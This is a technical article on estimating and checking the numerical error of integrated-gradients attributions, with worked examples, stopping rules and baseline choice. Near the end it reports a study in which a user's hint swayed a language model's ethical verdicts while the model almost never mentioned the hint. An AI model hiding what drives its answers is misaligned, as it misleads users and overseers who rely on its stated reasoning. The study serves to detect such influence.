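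The weighting helps if the gradient is largest near the input. For feature 1 of the running example, the attribution keeps 75% of its value, so the relative noise falls by 23%. But if the gradient is 1 up to α = 1/3 and 0 after that, the attribution falls to a sixth of its value and the relative noise becomes about 3.5 times as large. The second case may be closer to image classifiers with a black baseline, since Miglani and colleagues found that the output of such classifiers often rises early on the path.

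## How can the error of a finished attribution be checked?

A user needs at least two checks, because each common one misses some errors. The completeness gap measures the error in the total and takes only two extra forward passes, but it can be zero even when individual attributions are off by 100%. Doubling the number of nodes or repeating the estimate with new random ones can reveal those errors, but both can miss a narrow spike in the gradient. How the user decides when to stop adding nodes also matters, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of nodes was chosen in advance.

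### The completeness gap

The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus F(x) − F(x'). Exact attributions have a gap of zero, so any gap beyond rounding error comes from the numerical integration. Captum calls the gap the convergence delta and returns it only on request. The gap is a single number for each input and doesn't measure the error for each feature.

Feng and colleagues proved in 2026 that the gap equals the quadrature error of the summed integral. Let D(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α), which is the slope of the output along the line. For nodes α_k with weights w_k, the computed attributions add up to

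Σ_i (x_i − x_i') · Σ_k w_k · g_i(α_k) = Σ_k w_k · D(α_k)

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, F(x) − F(x') is the integral of D. Subtracting it gives

gap = Σ_k w_k · D(α_k) − ∫₀¹ D(α) dα

The right-hand side is the error from integrating D with the rule. Feng and colleagues state the theorem for the right-endpoint rule and a continuously differentiable F, but the same steps work for any nodes and weights. They also work for a ReLU network if the line crosses its kinks only at isolated points.

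They conclude that the gap is a reasonable stand-in for integration error, which is true of the total error. If e_i is the error in feature i's attribution, the gap equals e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n by the theorem. If the gap is 0.1, at least one of the n errors must therefore be 0.1/n or more. But a gap of zero doesn't limit the size of any e_i, because positive and negative errors can cancel.

If all the errors have the same sign, as with the right-endpoint rule in the running example, none can be larger than the gap. But a user rarely knows the signs in advance.

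In an example from Captum's documentation, the attribution errors have opposite signs and partly cancel in the gap. The example explains ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2)) at the input (5, 2) with a zero baseline and 100 nodes. It prints attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371 and a gap of 0.0057, which the documentation calls "approximation_error". The output starts to rise at α = 1/3, so the exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3. The errors are therefore about 0.0095 and −0.0038, and the first is larger than the gap.

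The gap must be computed from signed attributions. Achara and colleagues rank words by the size of their contributions, which is never negative, so they use the signed contributions for the sum check. Dividing the gap by F(x) − F(x') makes it easier to interpret, but the ratio becomes meaningless when the two outputs are nearly equal.

An average gap can hide bad cases. On a dataset with 6,941 features, Michiels and colleagues found a median gap of 0.0033 for ordinary integrated gradients, but the largest gap was about 211,000 times the smallest. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), which explains predictions about porous crystals, reports the share of explanations that pass a 5% tolerance. When all substructures moved from their references together, 96.4% of the explanations for one of its two models passed with 256 steps and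 99.2% passed with 512.

The same paper also moves one substructure at a time while holding the others fixed, so the gap directly measures the error in that substructure's score. This requires a separate integral for each substructure, and the scores measure something different from the joint attributions.

### A zero gap with attributions of 2 and 0

The following function has a gap of zero whatever the nodes:

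F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + (x_1 − x_2) · cos(50π(x_1 + x_2))

Take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). On the line between them x_1 = x_2 = α, so any term multiplied by x_1 − x_2 vanishes, and the path gradients are

g_1(α) = 1 + cos(100πα)

g_2(α) = 1 − cos(100πα)

The cosine completes 50 full cycles between α = 0 and α = 1, so its integral is zero and both exact attributions are 1.

Fifty right-endpoint nodes lie at 1/50, 2/50 and so on up to 1. The cosine is 1 at each node, so the computed attributions are 2 and 0. Their sum is 2, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0). The gap is zero because g_1 + g_2 equals 2 at every α, so any nodes whose weights sum to one give the correct total.

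With random nodes the gap is also zero in every run, but the spread of the sampled gradients gives an estimate of the uncertainty. Each path gradient has a variance of 1/2, so 50 nodes give a standard error of about 0.1. A typical run might give attributions of 1.1 ± 0.1 and 0.9 ± 0.1.

A trained network is unlikely to have such a regular gradient, but large contributions of opposite sign occur. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* examined a neuron in a digit-recognition network that was very active on pictures of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. The 16,384 paths leading on from the neuron made large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. The errors in such contributions can also cancel. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests, attributions that had passed the sum check were still off by 24 to 45% on average.

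### Checks for each feature

#### Doubling the nodes or changing the rule

One way to check the error is to compute the attributions with m nodes and again with 2m, then compare each feature's two values. Going from 50 to 100 nodes takes 50 more gradient evaluations with the right-endpoint rule and 100 more with the midpoint or Gauss–Legendre rule.

If the path gradient is smooth, doubling the number of nodes cuts the midpoint error to about a quarter, so the remaining error is about one third of the change in the attribution. For feature 1 of the running example, going from 10 to 20 midpoint nodes changes the attribution by 0.00125, and the remaining error is 0.00042. This relation fails when the gradient has jumps, as in ReLU networks.

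The cosine example shows how the check can fail. The table gives the two computed attributions, which should both be 1.

| Steps | Right endpoint | Trapezoid | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 50 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| 51 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 100 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Neither doubling the number of right-endpoint nodes from 25 to 50 nor switching to the trapezoid rule changes the attributions. Switching to 50 midpoint nodes reverses the order of the two features, and adding a single step gives the exact answer. Changing the number of steps by an irregular factor, such as from 50 to 107, is therefore safer than doubling it.

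The comparison should use the attribution values rather than their correlation. *GNN-VIEW* computes the correlation between the attributions at m and 2m steps, which was already high at four steps, even though the gap still exceeded 5% for some predictions. A correlation ignores any error that multiplies all attributions by the same factor. The paper treats 64 steps as the ground truth for its hurricane example because the attributions then account for 99.99% of the change in output. This suggests that the total is accurate, but the individual attributions can still be wrong, as in the cosine example, which reaches 100% with attributions of 2 and 0.

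In the paper on porous crystals, a score counts as stable if it changes by at most 5% plus 0.0001 electronvolts between two step counts. Without the absolute allowance, a score near zero could fail over a trivial change.

#### Independent random replicates

Plain random nodes provide a standard error in a single run. Stratified nodes don't, so the user has to repeat the estimate:

1. Divide the budget into K equal parts.
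2. Compute a complete set of attributions from each part, using new random nodes.
3. Average the K values for each feature.
4. Divide their standard deviation by √K to get the standard error.

If the replicates are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval from five replicates extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual two. More replicates give a more reliable standard error but make stratified estimates less accurate.

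#### Randomly shifted grids

Several evenly spaced grids, each with its own random shift, can also serve as replicates. On feature 1 of the running example, five grids of ten nodes each give a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.084 for 50 plain random nodes.

In the cosine example, a grid of ten nodes shifted by U gives attributions of 1 + cos(100πU) and 1 − cos(100πU). Both vary between 0 and 2 depending on the shift, so five grids would almost certainly reveal the problem. But the average of the five has a standard error of 0.32, three times that of 50 independent nodes.

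#### What agreement can miss

All these comparisons can fail when the gradient has a narrow spike. On the steep sigmoid, whose exact attribution is 1, going from 20 to 40 midpoint nodes raises the estimate only from about 0 to 0.0002. Five shifted grids of ten nodes all miss the spike in about 53% of cases, and their estimates are then almost identical but wrong. The gap reveals the failure in this example because there is only one feature.

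With two features, both kinds of check can fail together. Let h be the gradient of the steep sigmoid, and let F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 − x_2) · h((x_1 + x_2)/2), with the same baseline and input as before. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. The path gradients are h(α) and −h(α), so the gap is always zero. In about 55% of runs, 50 random nodes all miss the peak and give two attributions near zero with tiny standard errors. A valid range for the gradient would still show that 50 nodes are far too few.

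Narrow features do occur in trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, and evaluated it at sampled distances from another plane. Their exact method found a stretch that the samples missed, where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one.

#### Exact computation on small ReLU networks

The same method removes the integration error by taking one gradient in each linear piece of the path. This takes at most a few seconds on many small networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it wherever it is feasible. On their three image networks, it needed thousands of gradients per picture, so checking a sample of inputs makes more sense for networks of that size.

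Exact attributions account for the gradient along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so their only error is rounding. But the method requires a piecewise-linear output, and checking a sample of inputs this way doesn't guarantee that the chosen number of nodes is enough for other inputs.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A user may draw random nodes in batches and stop as soon as the gap or the standard error looks small. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* suggests such a rule for permutation SHAP, where sampling may continue until the standard errors fall below a preset threshold. This can save computation, but the usual Hoeffding bound no longer applies to the result, because it limits the share of bad estimates among all runs with m nodes, and the runs that stop at m are a selected group.

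The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from earlier has a gradient of 1 on half the line and 0 on the other half. A user who checks the standard error after eight nodes and stops if it is below 0.05 will stop only if all eight nodes land in the same half, which has a probability of 1/128. The average is then 0 or 1, so the error is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality with m = 8 limits the error to 0.48 with 95% probability, but every run that stops at this check exceeds that limit.

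Stopping on a small gap would be safe in this example, which has only one feature. In the cosine example, however, the gap is zero after the first random node, so the user would stop there with a standard error of 0.71.

Checking the estimate repeatedly also increases the chance that at least one check fails. If each of 20 checks can fail with probability 5%, the individual guarantees allow the probability of at least one failure to be as high as 100%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in online experiments, where companies watch the results continuously but use intervals meant for a fixed sample.

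The simplest fix is to choose m before drawing any nodes. A pilot run can help choose m if the user discards its nodes and draws new ones for the final estimate.

A user who looks K times can allow each look a failure probability of δ/K. The union bound then keeps the total failure probability at most δ. If the number of looks is unknown, the k-th look can use δ/(k(k + 1)), because these sum to at most δ however many looks there are. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind to make Hoeffding's inequality valid at every sample size at once.

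A time-uniform bound also covers every sample size but usually needs fewer nodes than splitting δ over every possible look. It gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that all contain the exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a gradient with range R, a simple version from Howard and colleagues has the error limit

0.85 · R · √((ln ln(2m) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ))/m)

The table shows how many nodes feature 1 of the running example needs for an error of at most 0.05, with R = 2 and δ = 0.05.

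| When the user may stop | Nodes |
|---|---|
| At a preset m | 2,952 |
| At any of ten preset looks | 4,794 |
| After any node, time-uniform bound | about 7,050 |
| After any node, δ/(k(k + 1)) | about 18,700 |

Checking the intervals early doesn't help here, because their width depends only on m and R. It helps when the target depends on the data, for example when the user only wants to know whether an attribution is positive. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of this type to test whether an image generator tolerates typing errors in its prompts. In one example, the test established the required robustness after 78 altered prompts. A fixed sample of 50 was too small, and one of 200 would have been larger than necessary.

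Checking the error during sampling also saves samples when the bound uses the variance. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) tested rules that stop sampling once the relative error is small enough. As the variance fell, the Hoeffding-type rule still needed about the same number of samples, while the other rules needed fewer. The paper's own rule needed 14 to 34% fewer than the next best.

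These bounds still require a valid range. Some confidence sequences avoid this requirement by relying on the normal approximation, but *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes them from sequences that hold at every finite sample size. Those that use the approximation can also be wrong when the sample has missed a spike.

Stopping at the first small gap is also risky with fixed nodes, even though they involve no δ. The gap and the changes in the individual attributions should both stay small at several larger values of m.

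### What to report

- The output explained, the baseline, and the values of F(x) and F(x').
- The rule for placing the nodes, the number of gradient evaluations including those used for checks, and the seed if the nodes are random.
- The signed gap for each explanation, or its median and worst values over a dataset.
- The standard error of each attribution discussed, or its change when the number of nodes changed.
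- The stopping rule and the number of looks.
- For any probability guarantee, the values of ε, δ and R, where R came from, and how many features the guarantee covers.

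## What does a small estimation error say about the model's behaviour?

If the estimation error is small, the computed attribution is close to the exact one. That can be enough to establish whether a feature's attribution is positive and which of two features has the larger attribution. It isn't enough to predict how the model's output will change when someone changes the feature, because even exact attributions can be wrong about that. In two language-model studies that varied the number of nodes, the findings changed little once there were at least four nodes, so much of the remaining mismatch between attributions and behaviour probably has causes other than estimation error.

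### Signs and rankings

Suppose a feature moves a distance of 1 from baseline to input, and its path gradient lies between −1 and 1. The range is 2, as for feature 1 of the running example, so Hoeffding's 95% error limit for 50 random nodes is 0.38. At that confidence level, an estimate of 0.5 implies that the exact attribution is at least 0.12, and therefore positive. If the estimate is 0.3, the sign remains uncertain because the exact attribution could be as low as −0.08.

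A nonzero attribution does imply that the model's output depends on the feature somewhere on the line, because otherwise all the feature's path gradients would be zero. A single nonzero gradient is enough to show this. An attribution of zero doesn't imply that the output is independent of the feature along the line, because positive and negative gradients can cancel.

As with standard errors, a comparison of two features should use the difference between their contributions at each node, (x_i − x_i') · g_i(α) − (x_j − x_j') · g_j(α). Let R be the range of this difference and D the exact gap between the two attributions. An interval around the estimated gap excludes zero with probability at least 1 − δ if

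m ≥ 2R² · ln(2/δ) / D²

This is Hoeffding's formula with a tolerance of D/2. The estimate may be too low by D/2, and the interval extends another D/2 below it.

In the running example, F = x_1² · x_2, the difference at each node is α², so R is 1 and D is 1/3. For δ = 0.05 the formula gives 67 nodes. It would take 710 nodes to guarantee with the same probability that separate intervals for the two features don't overlap, because separate intervals don't account for the correlation between the errors.

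The number of nodes grows as the inverse square of the gap:

| Gap D as a share of R | Random nodes for 95% |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67 |
| 1/10 | 738 |
| 1/100 | 73,778 |
| 1/1,000 | 7.4 million |

When the gap D is small, fixed interpolation points work better than random ones. The number of points the midpoint rule needs grows as 1/D if the gradients have jumps and as 1/√D if they are smooth, though a guarantee also requires a bound on the jumps or derivatives.

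People often rank features by the absolute value of their attributions. Attribution a is larger than attribution b in absolute value only if a − b and a + b have the same sign, so the user needs an interval for the sum as well as the difference.

A top-five list is certain only if every feature on it is separated from every feature off it. For a colour photograph with 150,528 features, this takes about 750,000 comparisons. Covering all of them with the union bound requires only 4.7 times as many nodes, whereas a gap between fifth and sixth place that is ten times smaller requires 100 times as many.

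It makes more sense to read a heatmap for its broad contrasts, and to treat pixels with nearly equal attributions as tied, than to read it as a ranking of every pixel. If 150,528 attributions were spread evenly over an interval as wide as R, separating one pair of neighbours in the ranking would take about 167 billion random nodes.

### Two baselines, two exact answers

A lender might score loan applicants with F = 2x_1 + x_2, where x_1 is annual income in tens of thousands and x_2 is years in the current job. An applicant with x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 5 scores 13. The lender could compare this applicant with a blank application or with the average applicant, who has x_1 = 5 and x_2 = 2.

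| Baseline | Income | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank application (0, 0) | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Average applicant (5, 2) | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Because the gradient is constant, a single node is enough to compute all these attributions exactly. Income is the main reason for a high score in the first row and counts against the applicant in the second, and both results are correct because they are answers to different questions.

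A baseline can also hide a feature completely. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0. With an all-zero baseline, this feature gets no credit for the model's prediction of high risk, although such a level would be fatal. A black baseline similarly gives no credit to black pixels, even if they make up the object in the picture.

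Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on 1,000 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred copy of the image did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests the result depends partly on how well the test matches the baseline. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise.

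"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" does not name a best baseline. It uses 500 samples for every method and notes that random baselines usually need more samples than a constant one, so its comparison may include some estimation error. The blood sugar and black pixel examples have no such error, because the feature equals its baseline value there and x_i − x_i' is exactly zero.

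Small changes to the input can matter as much as the choice of baseline. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) tested tiny perturbations designed to alter the explanation but not the predicted class. For integrated gradients on ordinarily trained models, only 47% of the top features stayed the same, and Kendall's rank correlation was 0.17. On models trained to resist such attacks, the figures were 84% and 0.78. Because the perturbation changes the gradients, using more interpolation points probably wouldn't restore the original ranking.

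### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs.

The researchers then compared integrated gradients with five other methods on four datasets. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, change the input and observe the output. The other three use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

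- On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants.
- On a news classifier, most pairs agreed on the exact position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over all pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90, but they ranked larger patches of the image.

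Little of this can be due to too few samples, because Krishna and colleagues increased the sample size until the explanations stopped changing significantly, or used far more samples than earlier work recommends.

Some of the disagreement between methods comes from how they are defined. On tabular data, integrated gradients consistently agreed with the gradient times the input and disagreed with the plain gradient. In the loan score, the plain gradient is 2 for income and 1 for years in the job for every applicant, because it measures the effect of one extra unit. Integrated gradients multiplies this gradient by the distance from the baseline, so years in the job ranks first when the baseline is the average applicant. For a linear score and a zero baseline, integrated gradients and the gradient times the input are identical.

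Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense until the user has decided which assumptions to accept.

### What the impossibility results rule out

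Even with the exact attribution, a user can't tell whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output. Suppose two models each have one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1. The first is F(x) = x. The second rises from 0 with slope 1.5 until x = 0.8, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both outputs rise by 1 between baseline and input, so the exact attribution is 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

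Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

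1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
2. The possible models include functions that behave as specified near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions whenever the specified behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, any attribution can occur together with any model behaviour near the input. If a user uses only the attribution to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, the probabilities of correctly recognising each kind add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

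The theorem shows that complete and linear attributions give no guarantee about local behaviour across all models in a rich class, but not that they are uninformative about a typical trained network. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues also try to show that the problem is common. They state that for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs in 25 to 50% of cases. They require only that the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, which isn't enough to guarantee that range. With n = 2, baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 both meet the condition, but the signs differ in 31% of models for the first and only 2% for the second.

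Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose and how much it changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these results little better than chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

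They computed integrated gradients with 20 steps, far fewer than Sotoudeh and Thakur's image networks needed on average for a 5% error. Estimation error may therefore have made the results somewhat worse. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because SHAP, which doesn't integrate along a path, did about as badly, and the theorem applies to exact attributions.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and evaluating the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect this with 92% probability and never raise a false alarm. They estimate that varying ten features together would require roughly 20,000 trials.

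*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose proof has been checked by computer in Lean, considers features that carry nearly the same information. When two features do, retraining can produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. A ranking that must put one feature above the other will either change from model to model or misdescribe some of them. Reporting a tie avoids this problem, as it does when the gap between two attributions is too small to resolve.

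### Noise in an accurate integral

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often highlight pixels unrelated to the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues list numerical error as one possible cause, but their experiments suggest another, which is large gradients along the path that point in similar directions. These gradients can belong to irrelevant pixels, and even an accurate estimate of the integral includes them.

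Their remedy, Guided Integrated Gradients, changes the path. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values. The attributions still add up to the change in output, and the method did better than others in nearly every reported experiment. However, each step depends on the previous one, so the gradients for one image can't be computed in parallel.

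Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path and change how each step is counted. They split a step into one part along the gradient and another at right angles to it. Moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the output unchanged, so they call this part noise and discard it. If the output changes by d during a step, feature i receives

d · g_i² / Σ_j g_j²

They say explicitly that they are not trying to reduce numerical error. They report large improvements on 11 image classifiers.

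But the discarded part can contain information that a user wants. For F = 5x_1 − 4x_2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 5 and −4. Those numbers are right, because moving x_2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 4 whatever x_1 is. IDGI gives 0.61 and 0.39. Every feature's share of a step has the same sign as the change in output, so the negative effect of x_2 disappears. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't linear, but argue that this matters little for deep networks.

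The gradients that both papers treat as noise are real properties of the model. They describe how it responds to half-dark images, which it may never receive in use. Someone who doesn't care about such images should choose another path or baseline instead of adding interpolation points.

### The case for integrated gradients

The main theoretical defence of integrated gradients is that it satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, among paths along which each feature only increases or only decreases, the straight line is the only one that both treats interchangeable features alike and gives the same attributions when a feature's units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They also prove that the attributions for smooth approximations to a ReLU network converge to those for the network itself as the approximations get closer, so the network's kinks don't make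 the method arbitrary.

These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem. The axioms specify how to divide a known change in output consistently, and the theorem shows that this division can't guarantee what a further small change would do. Completeness and linearity are among the axioms and also among the theorem's assumptions. A user has good reason to want both properties when accounting for the difference between an applicant and the average, but completeness is of little use in advising the applicant on what to change.

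Integrated gradients is also useful for finding which internal components of a network matter for a behaviour. A few gradient evaluations score all the components at once, whereas removing them one at a time takes a separate run for each. The straight-line path also suits internal activations, which have no natural set of axes. However one rotates the axes, a direction in which the activation doesn't differ from the baseline gets zero credit, whereas it can get some on a curved path. Choosing a baseline is as difficult for activations as for inputs.

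### Tests on language models

An attribution is usually called faithful if it reflects how the model works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this more precise by requiring that the scores predict the effects of a given set of interventions within some tolerance, and that the interventions put the model in states its training covered. Using more interpolation points can help meet the first requirement but not the second.

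Attribution patching, the simplest gradient method for internal components, uses one interpolation point. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by a single gradient, as described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these scores with the effects of actually replacing the activations. The scores explained only 27% of the variance and were about twice as large as the real effects. For the outliers the paper examined, the output followed a curve between the two activations, so the slope at one end overestimated the total change.

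More nodes should correct this kind of error, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested how many are needed. It used integrated gradients to find circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. With two steps, the circuit for one of three tasks was unfaithful. From three to 50 steps, the circuits were about equally faithful, and the paper used five. The scores still didn't match the measured effects closely, but they were good enough to select the right connections. The paper suggests that a baseline closer to the input than the usual zero may also reduce the number of steps needed.

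*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with different numbers of steps. The analysis measured a difference in similarity between attributions, which was between 0.06 and 0.10 with one to three steps and stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 with four to seven. Stopping at three steps would have missed more than half of the effect. Attributions to input words can need far more steps, as in the tests by Wang and Atanasova.

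Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, to judge ethical disputes. In some prompts, the user suggested that the author of the story was in the wrong. The researchers trained a module to edit the model's internal activations at each token so that the model's output would change as if someone had added or removed the suggestion.

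They used integrated gradients with 16 steps to divide the module's success among the individual edits. Then, for each response, they removed the five edits with the largest attributions and five random edits, one at a time. The table gives the median rank correlation between each score and the effect of removal. RelP is a faster method that needs only one modified backward pass.

| Score | Gemma | DeepSeek |
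|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients clearly did best. But choosing the five largest attributions makes a high correlation easier to reach, and the correlation was lower when Im and colleagues included every token in a small sample of responses. They suspect this is because most tokens have attributions near zero, where noise matters more.

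Many of the largest attributions were on line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question. When Im and colleagues replaced the original models' activations at such positions with those from the other version of the prompt, the difference in output fell by 16% for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, several times as much as when they did the same for an equal number of random tokens. A keyword search found that Gemma had mentioned the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses, so reading its answers would seldom have revealed the suggestion's influence.

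Even exact attributions wouldn't have given a perfect correlation in this test. Integrated gradients scales all the edits up together, while the test removes one and leaves the others in place. In the running example, resetting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the exact attributions are 2/3 and 1/3. A user could establish with near certainty that x_1 has the larger attribution and still be wrong to expect that removing it would change the output more.

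The way attributions are combined matters too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced influence from the prompt through the text that a model had already generated, instead of relating the prompt directly to the answer. On 500 examples from two question-answering datasets, this improved the results in all 40 comparisons across five attribution methods, by 11% on average, without improving the integration itself.

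Few studies measure how much unfaithfulness comes from using too few nodes, although this is easy to check. A researcher can repeat the faithfulness test with several times as many nodes. Any mismatch that remains once the individual attributions stop changing must have another cause.
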